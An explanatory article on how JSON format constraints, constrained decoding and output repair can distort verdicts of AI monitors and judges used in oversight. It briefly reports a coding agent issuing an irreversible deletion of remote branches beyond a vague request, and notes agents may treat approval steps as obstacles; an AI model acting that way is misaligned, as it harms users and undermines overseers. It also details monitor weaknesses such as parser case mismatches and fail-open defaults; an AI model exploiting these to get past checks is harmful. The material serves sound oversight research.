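# How format constraints and output repair distort AI judgments used in oversight

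## How a model's judgment becomes a recorded verdict

Language models now check much of the work that other AI systems do. The model writes text, but the software that uses its answer needs a value it can act on, such as "allow" or "block". To get that value, developers use format constraints, which are rules about the form of the model's answer, and output repair, which automatically corrects answers that break those rules. They intend both to leave the judgment unchanged. Researchers disagree about whether format constraints make judgments less accurate, and the question matters most where no person reads the model's text before the software acts on it.

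A monitor is a model that reads another AI system's outputs or actions and decides whether they are acceptable. A judge is a model that grades or compares outputs, usually in an evaluation. The verdict is the label or score that either one must return. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) treat a judge as a model plus a prompt (the instructions and material the model receives). Their judge returns a verdict with an explanation.

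Monitors already stand in for people in widely used products. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files. By default, it used to ask the user before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them, so the company built a mode in which a monitor decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that this mode had become the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue for a separate reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval step as another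 obstacle. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, 720 go to the reviewer, which denies seven, and only three of those denials end with a question to the user.

At that volume, programs read the verdicts. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) traces the demand for fixed formats to two facts: programs now consume model output, and models generate text by random sampling, which doesn't guarantee its structure. Code that checks whether a field equals "block" can't work out what a hedged paragraph recommends, as a person could.

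### A monitor reviews a delete command

In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a codebase, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server (a "remote" branch), or on both. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic wants its monitor to block this command, because the request was vague and the deletion destructive and irreversible.

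Suppose that a monitor reads the delete command before it runs and must answer in JSON, a text format that puts named fields inside braces. It has to give a rationale and a verdict of "allow" or "block". A valid answer looks like this:

```json
{
  "rationale": "The user asked to clean up old branches but did not mention the shared server. Deleting remote branches may destroy other people's work.",
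  "verdict": "block"
}
```

The developer can write the requirement down as a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values an output must have. The usual language for this is JSON Schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "rationale": {"type": "string"},
    "verdict": {"type": "string", "enum": ["allow", "block"]}
  },
  "required": ["rationale", "verdict"],
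  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The rationale may be any text, but the verdict must be one of the two words after "enum", and no third field may appear.

To get the monitor's verdict on the command, the software assembles a prompt, and the model generates text, sometimes after reasoning. Code called a parser then tries to extract a verdict from that text. If the parser fails, the software may repair the text, ask the model again, or fall back on a preset value. What happens to the branches depends on the recorded verdict, which is the one the software stores and acts on and may not match what the model wrote.

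### From the prompt to the text

The monitor's prompt contains only part of the record. Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes command results, and it also removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a command. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives a compact transcript that typically includes relevant command results but omits the main agent's hidden reasoning. These two monitors could disagree about the same delete command because only one received the list of branches.

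Some monitors reason in writing before deciding, and others do not. Anthropic's monitor does both, in two stages. The first stage is instructed to err toward blocking and answers only yes or no, without reasoning. If the answer is yes, a second stage receives the same prompt with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding.

It also matters where the reasons appear, because a model writes from left to right. A rationale that follows the verdict cannot have influenced it, although the model may have reasoned earlier in text that the software discards. The JSON object above puts the rationale before the verdict. The monitor prompt in *HARDE* (2026), a work on controlling agents at run time, instead puts the decision in the first field and a short reason in the third. In either order, the verdict can contradict the reasons, as when a model lists the dangers of deleting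 the branches but still writes "allow".

What the model writes, it writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With $\ell(v)$ for the score of token $v$,

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_{w} e^{\ell(w)}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks one token, either by a random draw according to these probabilities or by taking the most probable, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Every choice therefore changes the probabilities for everything after it.

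Nothing in this procedure rules out a badly formed answer. Constrained decoding does, by giving probability zero to every token that would break the required format. The step that does the work is masking. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write it in a form equivalent to this one:

$$p_C(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/Z & \text{if } v \text{ is permitted} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad Z = \sum_{w\ \text{permitted}} p(w)$$

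$Z$ is the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens. Dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1 again. Since $Z$ cannot exceed 1, this step never lowers a permitted token's probability. The formula needs at least one permitted token with a probability above zero, because otherwise $Z$ would be 0. In practice, the decoder can get the same result by adding negative infinity to each forbidden token's score before it computes probabilities, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains.

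Suppose the monitor has finished its rationale and just written the opening quotation mark of its verdict. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each candidate word is a single token.

| Next token | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| block | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| allow | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| escalate | 0.25 | 0 |
| all others | 0.15 | 0 |

Here $Z$ is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. "Block" is three times as probable as "allow" before and after renormalization. The constraint removes the 0.40 that the model had placed on other continuations, including the 0.25 it had placed on handing the decision to someone else.

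The decoder has to work out a new mask at every step because the valid tokens change as the text grows. An opening brace, for instance, can start a JSON object but is not valid halfway through a field name. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the component that computes the mask as a completion engine. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the next one in the text so far, and returns a list with a one for each token that passes and a zero for each that fails. To get the rules for this check, OpenAI converts the developer's schema into a grammar, which defines the valid strings (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024).

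The model's tokens do not line up with the units of the grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that a token can cover several grammatical units or only part of one. A single token might hold both a closing quotation mark and the comma after it, and "block" might take two tokens. So the engine has to check whether the output could still be validly completed after each candidate token, not just whether the token is itself a valid word.

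For the delete command, the mask blocks very few tokens while the model writes its rationale, because almost any text is a valid string. Nearly all the tokens it blocks are at the field names, the punctuation and the verdict.

### Four ways of obtaining a format

The simplest method is a format request, which is an instruction in the prompt to answer in a given format. Nothing enforces the instruction, so the model can still write something else. The *HARDE* prompt tells the model to "return strict JSON only" with four named fields. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a work on detecting sabotage by AI agents, the monitor prompt instead tells the model to think through the transcript and then end with a suspicion score from 0 to 100 inside a verdict tag.

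A provider's JSON mode guarantees somewhat more. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, JSON mode ensures that the output is valid JSON, apart from certain edge cases, but not that it fits a particular schema. The monitor could return an object whose only field is "decision", or one whose verdict is "needs review", and JSON mode would accept both. JSON mode also needs an explicit instruction to produce JSON. Without one, the model may emit blank space until it reaches the token limit, so OpenAI's API rejects any request that does not contain the word "JSON".

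Schema-enforced constrained decoding builds the mask from the developer's own schema. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this and guarantee that the output will match the schema, with some exceptions. The model may refuse the request on safety grounds and return the refusal instead of the object, or it may reach its length limit before the object is complete. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* adds that the capitalization of a permitted value may differ from the schema without triggering an error. The guarantee covers only the output's form, and OpenAI warns that a valid object can still contain wrong values.

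When a developer turns on enforcement, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany the request) explaining the expected format. This changes what the model reads as well as what it can write, so comparing results with enforcement on and off does not isolate the effect of the mask. The order of fields also depends on the service. OpenAI's models follow the order of the schema, whereas Anthropic's write all required fields before any optional ones. If the developer of the branch monitor marked only the rationale as optional, an Anthropic model would write the verdict first, even if the schema listed the rationale first.

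The remaining method lets the model reason freely and imposes the format afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues describe two versions. In one, a first call produces ordinary prose and a second call, possibly to a different model, converts it to the required format. In the other, a single model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the decoder then applies the mask. The two-call version adds another point where the verdict can change, because the model in the second call has to interpret the prose from the first.

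### From the text to the action

Without enforcement, the monitor might produce this:

```text
Here is my review:
{"rationale": "The user did not allow the deletion of remote branches.", "verdict": "block"
```

A person would read it as a "block" verdict, but many parsers would reject it because a sentence precedes the JSON object and the closing brace is missing. Biskupski and Kleber distinguish between requiring pure JSON and requiring only that valid JSON appear somewhere in the text. The opening sentence breaks only the stricter rule, while the missing brace breaks both. Strong models make such mistakes too. Biskupski and Kleber saw Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, omit closing brackets and put stray spaces in field names and verdicts, so they loosened their parser.

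A parser can also return the wrong verdict without reporting an error. One that searched the text above for the first occurrence of either permitted word would find "allow" in the rationale. Capitalization can cause the same harm less noticeably. If the monitor returns "Block" but the code stops the command only when the verdict is exactly "block", the command runs and deletes the branches. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare such values.

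When the parser finds nothing it can use, the software can attempt a repair, which is any automatic change to a malformed output that lets the parser accept it. Deleting the opening sentence and adding a brace would recover the "block" verdict here. If the text had broken off just before the verdict, the software could fill the field only by inventing one. The software can instead retry by asking the model again. OpenAI's guide suggests that developers who use JSON mode validate outputs and potentially retry, and Anthropic recommends retrying with a higher length limit when an answer was cut off. But a retry produces a new answer, which may be "allow" even if the unreadable first one was "block".

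If no attempt yields a valid verdict, the software records a default. The system fails open if that default allows the action and fails closed if it blocks it. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the summary of a change to the Codex code, describes a reviewer that fails closed when it times out, fails to start, returns malformed output or hits any other review error. That version approved an action automatically only if its risk score was below 80, so the software, rather than the model, set the cutoff between approval and denial. According to OpenAI's current documentation, Codex treats timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. Software that stored both as "block" would lose that distinction.

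The recorded verdict alone determines whether the action runs. If it is "allow", the delete command runs. If it is "block", Claude Code returns the denial and its reason to the agent and tells it to look for a safer path. After three consecutive denials, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is available. In a pipeline that counted unreadable answers as denials, three consecutive answers with a missing brace would stop the agent, even if the monitor had judged every action acceptable.

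## The case that format requirements damage judgment

A model does much of its reasoning in the same stream of tokens as its answer, so a rule about the tokens may also restrict the reasoning. This is the main argument against format constraints, and researchers who make it expect a required format to produce answers that look better but are wrong more often. That would make a monitor worse, because software can detect a missing brace but can't tell that a well-formed "allow" should have been "block".

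The usual measure of the damage is the format tax, a model's accuracy with free-form answers minus its accuracy under a required format.

### The first broad measurements

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic evidence for this view. They tested five models on seven tasks. Three tasks needed step-by-step reasoning: solving grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, joining the last letters of a list of words, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. The other four required the model to choose a label, such as one of 49 diseases for a patient's profile.

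The models answered in plain text, under a format request, in JSON mode where it was available, or in free prose that was then converted to the required format. The format requests specified JSON, XML or YAML, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Because small changes in wording can change scores, Tam and colleagues used nine versions of each prompt. They also had a language model extract the final answers so that unusual phrasing would not count as a mistake.

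On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.6% in plain text and 49.3% when asked to follow a JSON schema. LLaMA 3 8B, a small open model, fell from 74.7% to 48.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. When the prompt asked for JSON without giving a schema, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7%. Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more. Some of the largest losses came in JSON mode, where Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 65.4% in plain text to 0.7% on the last-letter task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 56.7% to 1.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every JSON-mode response, so it answered without working through the problem first.

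Tam and colleagues first suspected parsing errors, then rejected them as the main cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON failed to parse on only 0.13% of the maths problems, far too few to explain a loss of 27 points. But parsing could account for nearly all of Claude 3 Haiku's drop from 86.5% to 23.4% on the same problems, because 60% of its JSON answers failed to parse. Critics also dispute the wider finding. Kurt blames prompt design and parsing, according to *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), and the experiments in *Constrained Decoding* point to differences between prompts.

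On the labelling tasks, a required format often helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the right disease 41.6% of the time in plain text, 60.3% under a JSON request and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by narrowing the possible answers, but this is doubtful because JSON mode enforces no schema and would have accepted any disease name. A monitor's job is closer to choosing a label than to solving a maths problem, and the labelling results give only weak support to the case that format requirements damage judgment.

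### What a model cannot compute without working

GPT-3.5 Turbo's collapse on the last-letter task suggests that a model has no chance to work anything out when it must answer at once. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *CRANE*.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and it produces each token with one pass through them. If the only permitted outputs are "allow" and "block", it gets one pass, or a few if a word takes several tokens, however long the transcript is. Earlier work in complexity theory showed that a simple kind of circuit can reproduce such a pass. The circuit consists of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. It may have more gates for longer inputs, within limits, but its depth (the number of gates on the longest path through it) stays constant. The yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve form a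 class called TC⁰. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any finite set $G$ of permitted outputs,

$$\mathcal{L}_G(x) = \mathrm{Th}_n(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ of length } n$$

where $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the model restricted to $G$ and $\mathrm{Th}_n$ is a threshold circuit of this kind for inputs of length $n$. The proof assumes that the numerical precision of the model's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

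TC⁰ includes counting, addition and multiplication, but it appears to leave out any problem that needs a chain of steps whose length grows with the input. *CRANE* gives the example of reachability, the problem of deciding whether any route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. A monitor would face this problem if it had to decide whether an agent's account could reach a payroll database through a series of permissions, each of which unlocks the next. Reachability is among the hardest problems in a class called NL. Most complexity theorists believe that NL is larger than TC⁰, and if they are right, no model that must answer immediately can solve reachability for networks of every size. A model that may write out its working first can solve it, because every token it writes gives it another pass.

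The theorem's limit comes from how much the model may write, not from masking itself, so a model that chose to answer in one word would face the same limit. Banerjee and colleagues prove the limit only for finite sets of outputs, so it does not cover the branch monitor's schema, whose free-text rationale allows infinitely many. They also show that a grammar with room for reasoning before the answer can restore the lost power. The theorem gives no error rate for the transcripts that a monitor reads. Among real monitors, the yes-or-no first stage of Anthropic's monitor is the closest match to the theorem's conditions.

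Their experiments support this. Nine open models solved maths word problems in which variables replaced the numbers. With constrained decoding, eight scored within two points of their scores when answering freely without working, and the ninth scored five points higher. When they could write out their working, seven of the nine beat their constrained scores by two to eight points. So constrained decoding hardly lowered scores here, and the lack of working lowered them more.

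*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 56.3% of a set of hard competition problems in free text, but 17.0% when the prompt requested a JSON object containing only an answer. Adding a field for reasoning raised the score to 58.7%.

### Text the model would rarely write

Others blame masking itself. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, start from $Z$, the permitted tokens' total probability before the mask. They measure the distortion at each step with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Masking multiplies every permitted token's probability by the same factor, $1/Z$, so the measure reduces to

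$$\mathrm{KL}(p_C \,\|\, p) = \sum_{v\ \text{permitted}} p_C(v)\,\log\frac{p_C(v)}{p(v)} = \log\frac{1}{Z}$$

In the delete-command example, $Z$ was 0.60 at the verdict, which gives a distortion of about 0.5. If the model had been likely to open with ordinary prose and had given the first brace a probability of 1%, the distortion at that brace would be about 4.6. Reddy and colleagues add up these distortions over the whole output and call the expected total a "projection tax".

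A large distortion at the opening brace does no harm by itself, because the brace is not part of the judgment. But every later token depends on that opening, which the model would almost never have written, and this may shift the probabilities where the answer goes. Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with the equation 3(2*x* − 1) = 81. Under constrained decoding, their model answered 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. When the model wrote a free-form draft first, the same decoding gave the correct answer, 14.

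On GSM8K, drafting first raised the score of a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from 15.2% to 39.0%. This doesn't settle what caused the lower score, because the draft both reduced the distortion and let the model work through the problem before answering. Without a draft, the model might have answered 27 even with no mask.

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared eleven open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with and without constrained decoding. They too found that constraints pushed models into lower-probability wording. Models trained to follow instructions, as most monitors are, usually did worse under constraints on tasks that required a written answer. Mistral 7B, for example, fell from 81.1% to 73.7% on questions about a passage. Llama 3.1 8B followed 84.1% of a set of explicit instructions without constraints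 and 52.6% with them. Part of that drop may come from conflicting rules, since some of the instructions prohibit particular punctuation marks and JSON requires punctuation. Some models without instruction training improved under constraints.

### Wrong answers in valid schemas

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied models small enough to run on a phone or cheap hardware. In the main experiment, each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered 1,000 synthetic problems in all five output modes. Ray's baseline is a format request for JSON, so the "constraint tax" compares enforcing JSON with requesting it and differs from the format tax. The measure also counts any gain from enforcement as a tax of zero.

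Schema enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Ray worries most about these, because a malformed output at least triggers an error, while a wrong value in a valid object passes straight to the next program. In this experiment, though, enforcement only slightly reduced the share of outputs that were both correct and usable, from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many correct answers produced under the format request were in broken JSON. The models also failed most of the problems with or without enforcement, which makes them poor stand-ins for a competent monitor.

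Ray's calendar test is harder to dismiss. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a JSON object that a calendar program could use. When the model was only asked for the format, all 200 objects were valid and 91.5% were correct. When the same schema was enforced, all 200 were still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the object listed 180 minutes, although the date, time, attendee and topic were correct. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error. That looks more like a problem with one field than a general loss of understanding, so the 43.5-point drop may not carry over to other schemas. But a monitor's schema has one field that matters far more than the rest, so an error in a single field could still be serious.

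One of Ray's small models, SmolLM2 1.7B, became more accurate under enforcement because it produced such poor JSON otherwise. But Qwen2.5 3B lost 15.3 points. Ray leaves open whether the effect disappears in larger models.

Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, found that constrained decoding sharply reduced one very large model's accuracy. The benchmark compares JSON with TOON, a compact format intended to use fewer tokens, by having 21 models write out four records, such as an order and an invoice, ten times each. When simply asked for JSON, Hermes-4-405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, got 92.5% of the records right on the first attempt. Under constrained decoding, it got 35.0% right, or 14 of 40. It then reached 100% after up to three retries, in which the software returned the previous output with an error message and asked again. Matveev calls these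 repair cycles, but they are not repairs in the sense used here. The software also started them whenever a record differed from a known correct one, and a working monitor has no correct verdict to compare against.

Most of the other models in the benchmark barely changed. The smaller Hermes model fell from 75.0% to 37.5%, and one weak model rose from 0% to 75.0%. Size evidently doesn't prevent the drop, but the problem may lie with the Hermes family or with the way the provider ran those models.

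Fan's experiments separate the effect of the format from the effect of a longer prompt. On the competition problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% in free text but 52.5% when asked for a long JSON structure. It scored 80.7% when asked for the same content in prose, so the longer instructions explain only part of the drop. Haiku also ran out of tokens on 49% of its JSON responses, and quadrupling the limit raised its score to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and still fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no measurable drop at first, but reruns with the same structure scored only 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in the provider's service. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on another set of competition problems, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.092).

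Fan argues that a format requirement reduces accuracy when the task already uses nearly all of the model's capacity. If so, a monitor's accuracy would fall most on its hardest cases, and a test made up of easy cases would not reveal the problem.

### How much of this concerns judging

None of these experiments had a model assess another system's work. *CRANE*, Ray and Fan mostly tested reasoning, though Ray's calendar task tested tool use, and Matveev tested how well models copied given facts into a record. The labelling tasks are closer to assessment, and the evidence from them is mixed. Besides the gains Tam and colleagues found, Schall and de Melo report that multiple-choice scores mostly held steady when the model had to answer inside a JSON field. But two of their six instruction-trained models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, lost 12 to 13 points on a broad test of knowledge.

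*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much a judge's verdicts vary between repeated runs, recommends schema enforcement as standard practice because unreadable verdicts would otherwise contaminate the measurements. It does so while citing Tam and colleagues for the possibility that an enforced judge behaves differently from a free-form one. Early trials with free-form verdicts showed similar instability, so enforcement did not create the variation, but the trials do not show whether it made the verdicts less accurate.

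Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, set a task much closer to a judge's. Qwen3-8B answered questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, it diagnosed its error and tried again. In one condition, it wrote the diagnosis in free prose. In the other, constrained decoding made it choose one of five error categories and add a rule for correcting the error. Four categories covered substantive errors, such as looking in the wrong paragraph or inventing a fact, and the fifth was "formatting mismatch". Like many judges, the model had to pick a label from a fixed list with no "unsure" option.

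Over 100 questions, final accuracy was 50% with free diagnoses and 38% with constrained ones, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). With the constraint, 23 questions went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, a flip rate (the share of items whose outcome changed) of 34%. The model chose "formatting mismatch" in 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, and on 58 questions it repeated the same formatting error until its attempts ran out. Zhou calls this pattern, in which the model keeps correcting the surface of its answer without addressing the underlying mistake, "structure snowballing".

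The 96 diagnoses are weaker evidence than they seem, because the scoring required an exact match with the answer key. In one case the model answered "Three" where the key had "three centuries", and "formatting mismatch" was the correct diagnosis. Zhou considers this kind of scoring the main reason for the skew. The constrained condition also introduced the five categories and an instruction to name the earliest error, so the mask was not the only change. The accuracy figures describe the model's later answers, which only indirectly indicate whether its diagnoses were right.

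*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on judging. It tests five open models on judgments such as grammar, similarity of meaning and answer quality, given once as a rating from 1 to 5 and once as a label. In one example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked for a yes-or-no classification.

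Feldhus and colleagues then traced which internal components produced each answer. They found that a shared group in the middle and later layers did the evaluating under both formats, while separate components near the end turned the result into a rating or a label. They attribute the inconsistency to those final components and conclude that the underlying evaluation stays stable. If they are right, the format damages the expression of a judgment more than the judgment itself, but this still matters where software acts only on the recorded verdict. However, their comparison changed the question along with the format. A rating of 3 out of 5 does not clearly contradict a "No", and the comparison does not show whether requiring JSON would change the answer to the same yes-or-no question.

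## The case that constraints are harmless or helpful

Researchers who defend format constraints accept that scores often fall when a model has to answer in JSON, but dispute the cause. In many experiments that show a drop, the constrained model also had a different prompt or less room to reason, and either could lower its score. The defenders prefer to compare answers to the same prompt with and without enforcement, and in their own tests, enforcement rarely lowers accuracy and sometimes raises it.

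### The dispute over the first measurements

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the findings of Tam and colleagues on behalf of .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding software. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, but Kurt published the code used to rerun the experiments so that others could check it.

Kurt mainly objects that the prompts were unequal. On the last-letter task, the plain-text prompt specified the sentence the model should use for its answer. One of the JSON-mode prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" but named no tool, never mentioned JSON and gave no schema, so even a person could not have worked out the required format from it. Kurt adds that JSON mode guarantees nothing about the values returned, so a bad result in JSON mode is weak evidence about constrained decoding.

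The other main objection concerns the parser, for which Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku. Kurt rescored their recorded plain-text answers from Llama 3 8B without running the model again. A strict pattern that accepted only four letters after "answer is" gave an accuracy of 35%. Haiku's extraction gave 57%, and a looser set of patterns, which also accepted answers such as "e-S-S-E", gave 61%. Kurt wrote the looser patterns after seeing which answers the strict one had missed, so they might do worse on new text. Still, changing the parser shifted the score for the same answers by up to 26 points. But this doesn't explain the loss that Tam and colleagues found. Haiku gave the plain-text answers a lower score than Kurt's looser patterns did, so a better parser would have widened the gap between plain text and JSON.

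Kurt then reran the last-letter task on Llama 3 8B with 150 questions. The new JSON prompt described the schema and included a worked example in the right format.

| Prompt | Not enforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 65% (strict parser), 66% (looser parser) | 68% |
| JSON | 73% | 77% |

Switching from the plain-text prompt to the JSON prompt raised the unenforced score by seven or eight points, more than enforcement added to either prompt. Kurt points out that anyone who compared unenforced JSON (73%) with enforced plain text (68%) would have blamed enforcement for a difference between prompts.

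The rerun gives no sign of harm, but it is weak evidence for Kurt's stronger claim that enforcement improves performance. The four-point gain on 150 questions is about six answers, which could easily be chance. The gains on the other two reasoning tasks were one point and three points. Kurt's schema also did more than fix the format, because it allowed only four-letter answers, which ruled out some wrong ones in advance. Kurt reran only one model, so the rerun did not test the much larger drops that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed in JSON mode.

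An independent developer who had read both sides reported that GPT-4o-mini did worse on some tasks with structured outputs, while the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less clear-cut (dylancastillo.co, *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, 2024).

### The same prompt with and without enforcement

Nguyen and colleagues ran a much larger matched comparison on eleven open models. Ten, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, were given the problems to solve, and the eleventh only converted other models' prose into the required format. The tasks included GSM8K, the last-letter task and a harder last-letter task with eight names instead of four. In each comparison, only the constraint changed, while the prompt and the format that counted as correct stayed the same.

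The researchers distinguish three kinds of constraint by what each rules out. A format constraint enforces the structure of the output but lets the answer field hold any text. A validity constraint also limits the answer to values that the task allows, such as exactly four letters. A reasoning constraint fixes part of the model's working, and in these experiments it forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step".

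They also varied where the model reasoned. In one arrangement it wrote its reasoning inside a JSON field, and in another it reasoned in ordinary prose before writing a short JSON answer. These are some of the average accuracies on the four-name task, in percent:

| Model and place of reasoning | Format request only | Format constraint added | Validity constraint also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, inside JSON | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
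| Llama 3 8B, prose first | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, inside JSON | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, prose first | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, inside JSON | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, prose first | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |

Adding the format constraint alone did not lower any of the ten models' average accuracy on either version of the task, in either arrangement. This agrees with a theorem in the same work that, for a fixed prompt and reasoning, a mask that permits the correct answer cannot make that answer less probable.

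The largest gains from enforcement are less impressive than they look. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when asked for JSON and 86.7% with format and validity constraints, but only 0.2% of its unenforced answers parsed. The parser rejected any JSON object that followed an explanation or sat inside a Markdown code fence (the marks that set off a block of code), and many parsers in use would accept both. Nguyen and colleagues reply that a developer who accepts fenced JSON should write a schema that permits it, because the mask would otherwise forbid answers the developer considers correct. That is consistent, but it means much of the gain comes from a strict parser. Qwen3.5 9B, whose unenforced JSON parsed 98.2% of the time, improved only from 91.2% to 91.9%.

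Validity constraints helped more consistently, by up to 17.4 points. They often corrected a slip between the reasoning and the answer. In one case a model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya". With the constraint, it had to supply a fourth letter and wrote "oyaa". A monitor would benefit less from such a constraint. Its verdict must be "allow" or "block", but both are valid in every case, so the constraint cannot steer it toward the right one.

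The reasoning constraint generally raised accuracy on GSM8K and on a set of 2026 competition problems, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on the competition problems by 6.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the constraint's value depends on the model and the task, and that developers will rarely know in advance which line of reasoning to enforce.

JSON itself can still be harmful. With both constraints in place, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned in prose first. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt, and Kurt's rerun gives some support for that. Kurt also had Llama 3 8B reason inside an enforced JSON object on the four-name task, and it scored 77%, so something other than enforcement must explain most of the difference between 2% and 77%. The prompts are the most likely explanation, because only Kurt's included a worked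 example.

These results seem to conflict with Ray's calendar test, in which enforcement nearly halved accuracy. The results may differ because the calendar object had several fields that could go wrong, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used objects with one or two. They leave harder problems with more complex formats to future work.

### A search for causal effects

Even a matched comparison can mislead if the difference between two scores is partly noise. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used causal inference, statistical methods for working out which of several factors produces an outcome. They tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks, one of which they built. By ordinary metrics, structured output seemed to help in some cases, hurt in others and make no difference in the rest.

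The analysis considered five possible causal structures. In two of them, both the instructions and the output format influence what the model writes, in two others only one does, and in the last neither does. It found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the remaining five, the specific instructions were part of the cause. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, was less sensitive to the format than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

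If this is right, many of the reported gains and losses from structured output come from the wording of the instructions or from chance. But the effect may not be zero, since a small one could go unnoticed in each scenario. The tasks also tested reasoning, not judging.

### Choosing from a list of labels

A small test by Nguyen and colleagues comes closer to what a monitor does. Four Qwen models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Restricting the output to those two words left accuracy unchanged for three of the models and raised it from 94.6% to 94.8% for the fourth. One would expect this result if the models were already writing one of the two words. The software always took the most probable token, so the restriction could change an answer only when it ruled out the model's first choice.

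In another condition, the prompt still specified "Positive" or "Negative", but the decoder excluded both words and permitted only substitutes close in meaning, such as "Good", "Impressive", "Bad" and "Critical". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. Nguyen and colleagues see this as promising for content filtering, because the models mostly kept the right meaning. But the lost accuracy is a concern for monitors, because a developer who asks for "safe" or "unsafe" in the prompt but permits only "allow" or "block" in the schema creates a similar mismatch.

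### Tests on judges and on rule-bound decisions

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges assess an AI agent's plan for using software tools. A plan might set out which functions to call, and in what order, to find out whether a purchase was unusual. The judge scores the plan on four points, including the choice of tools and the order of the calls. A fixed program scores the same plan against a known correct one, and the benchmark measures how closely the two sets of scores agree.

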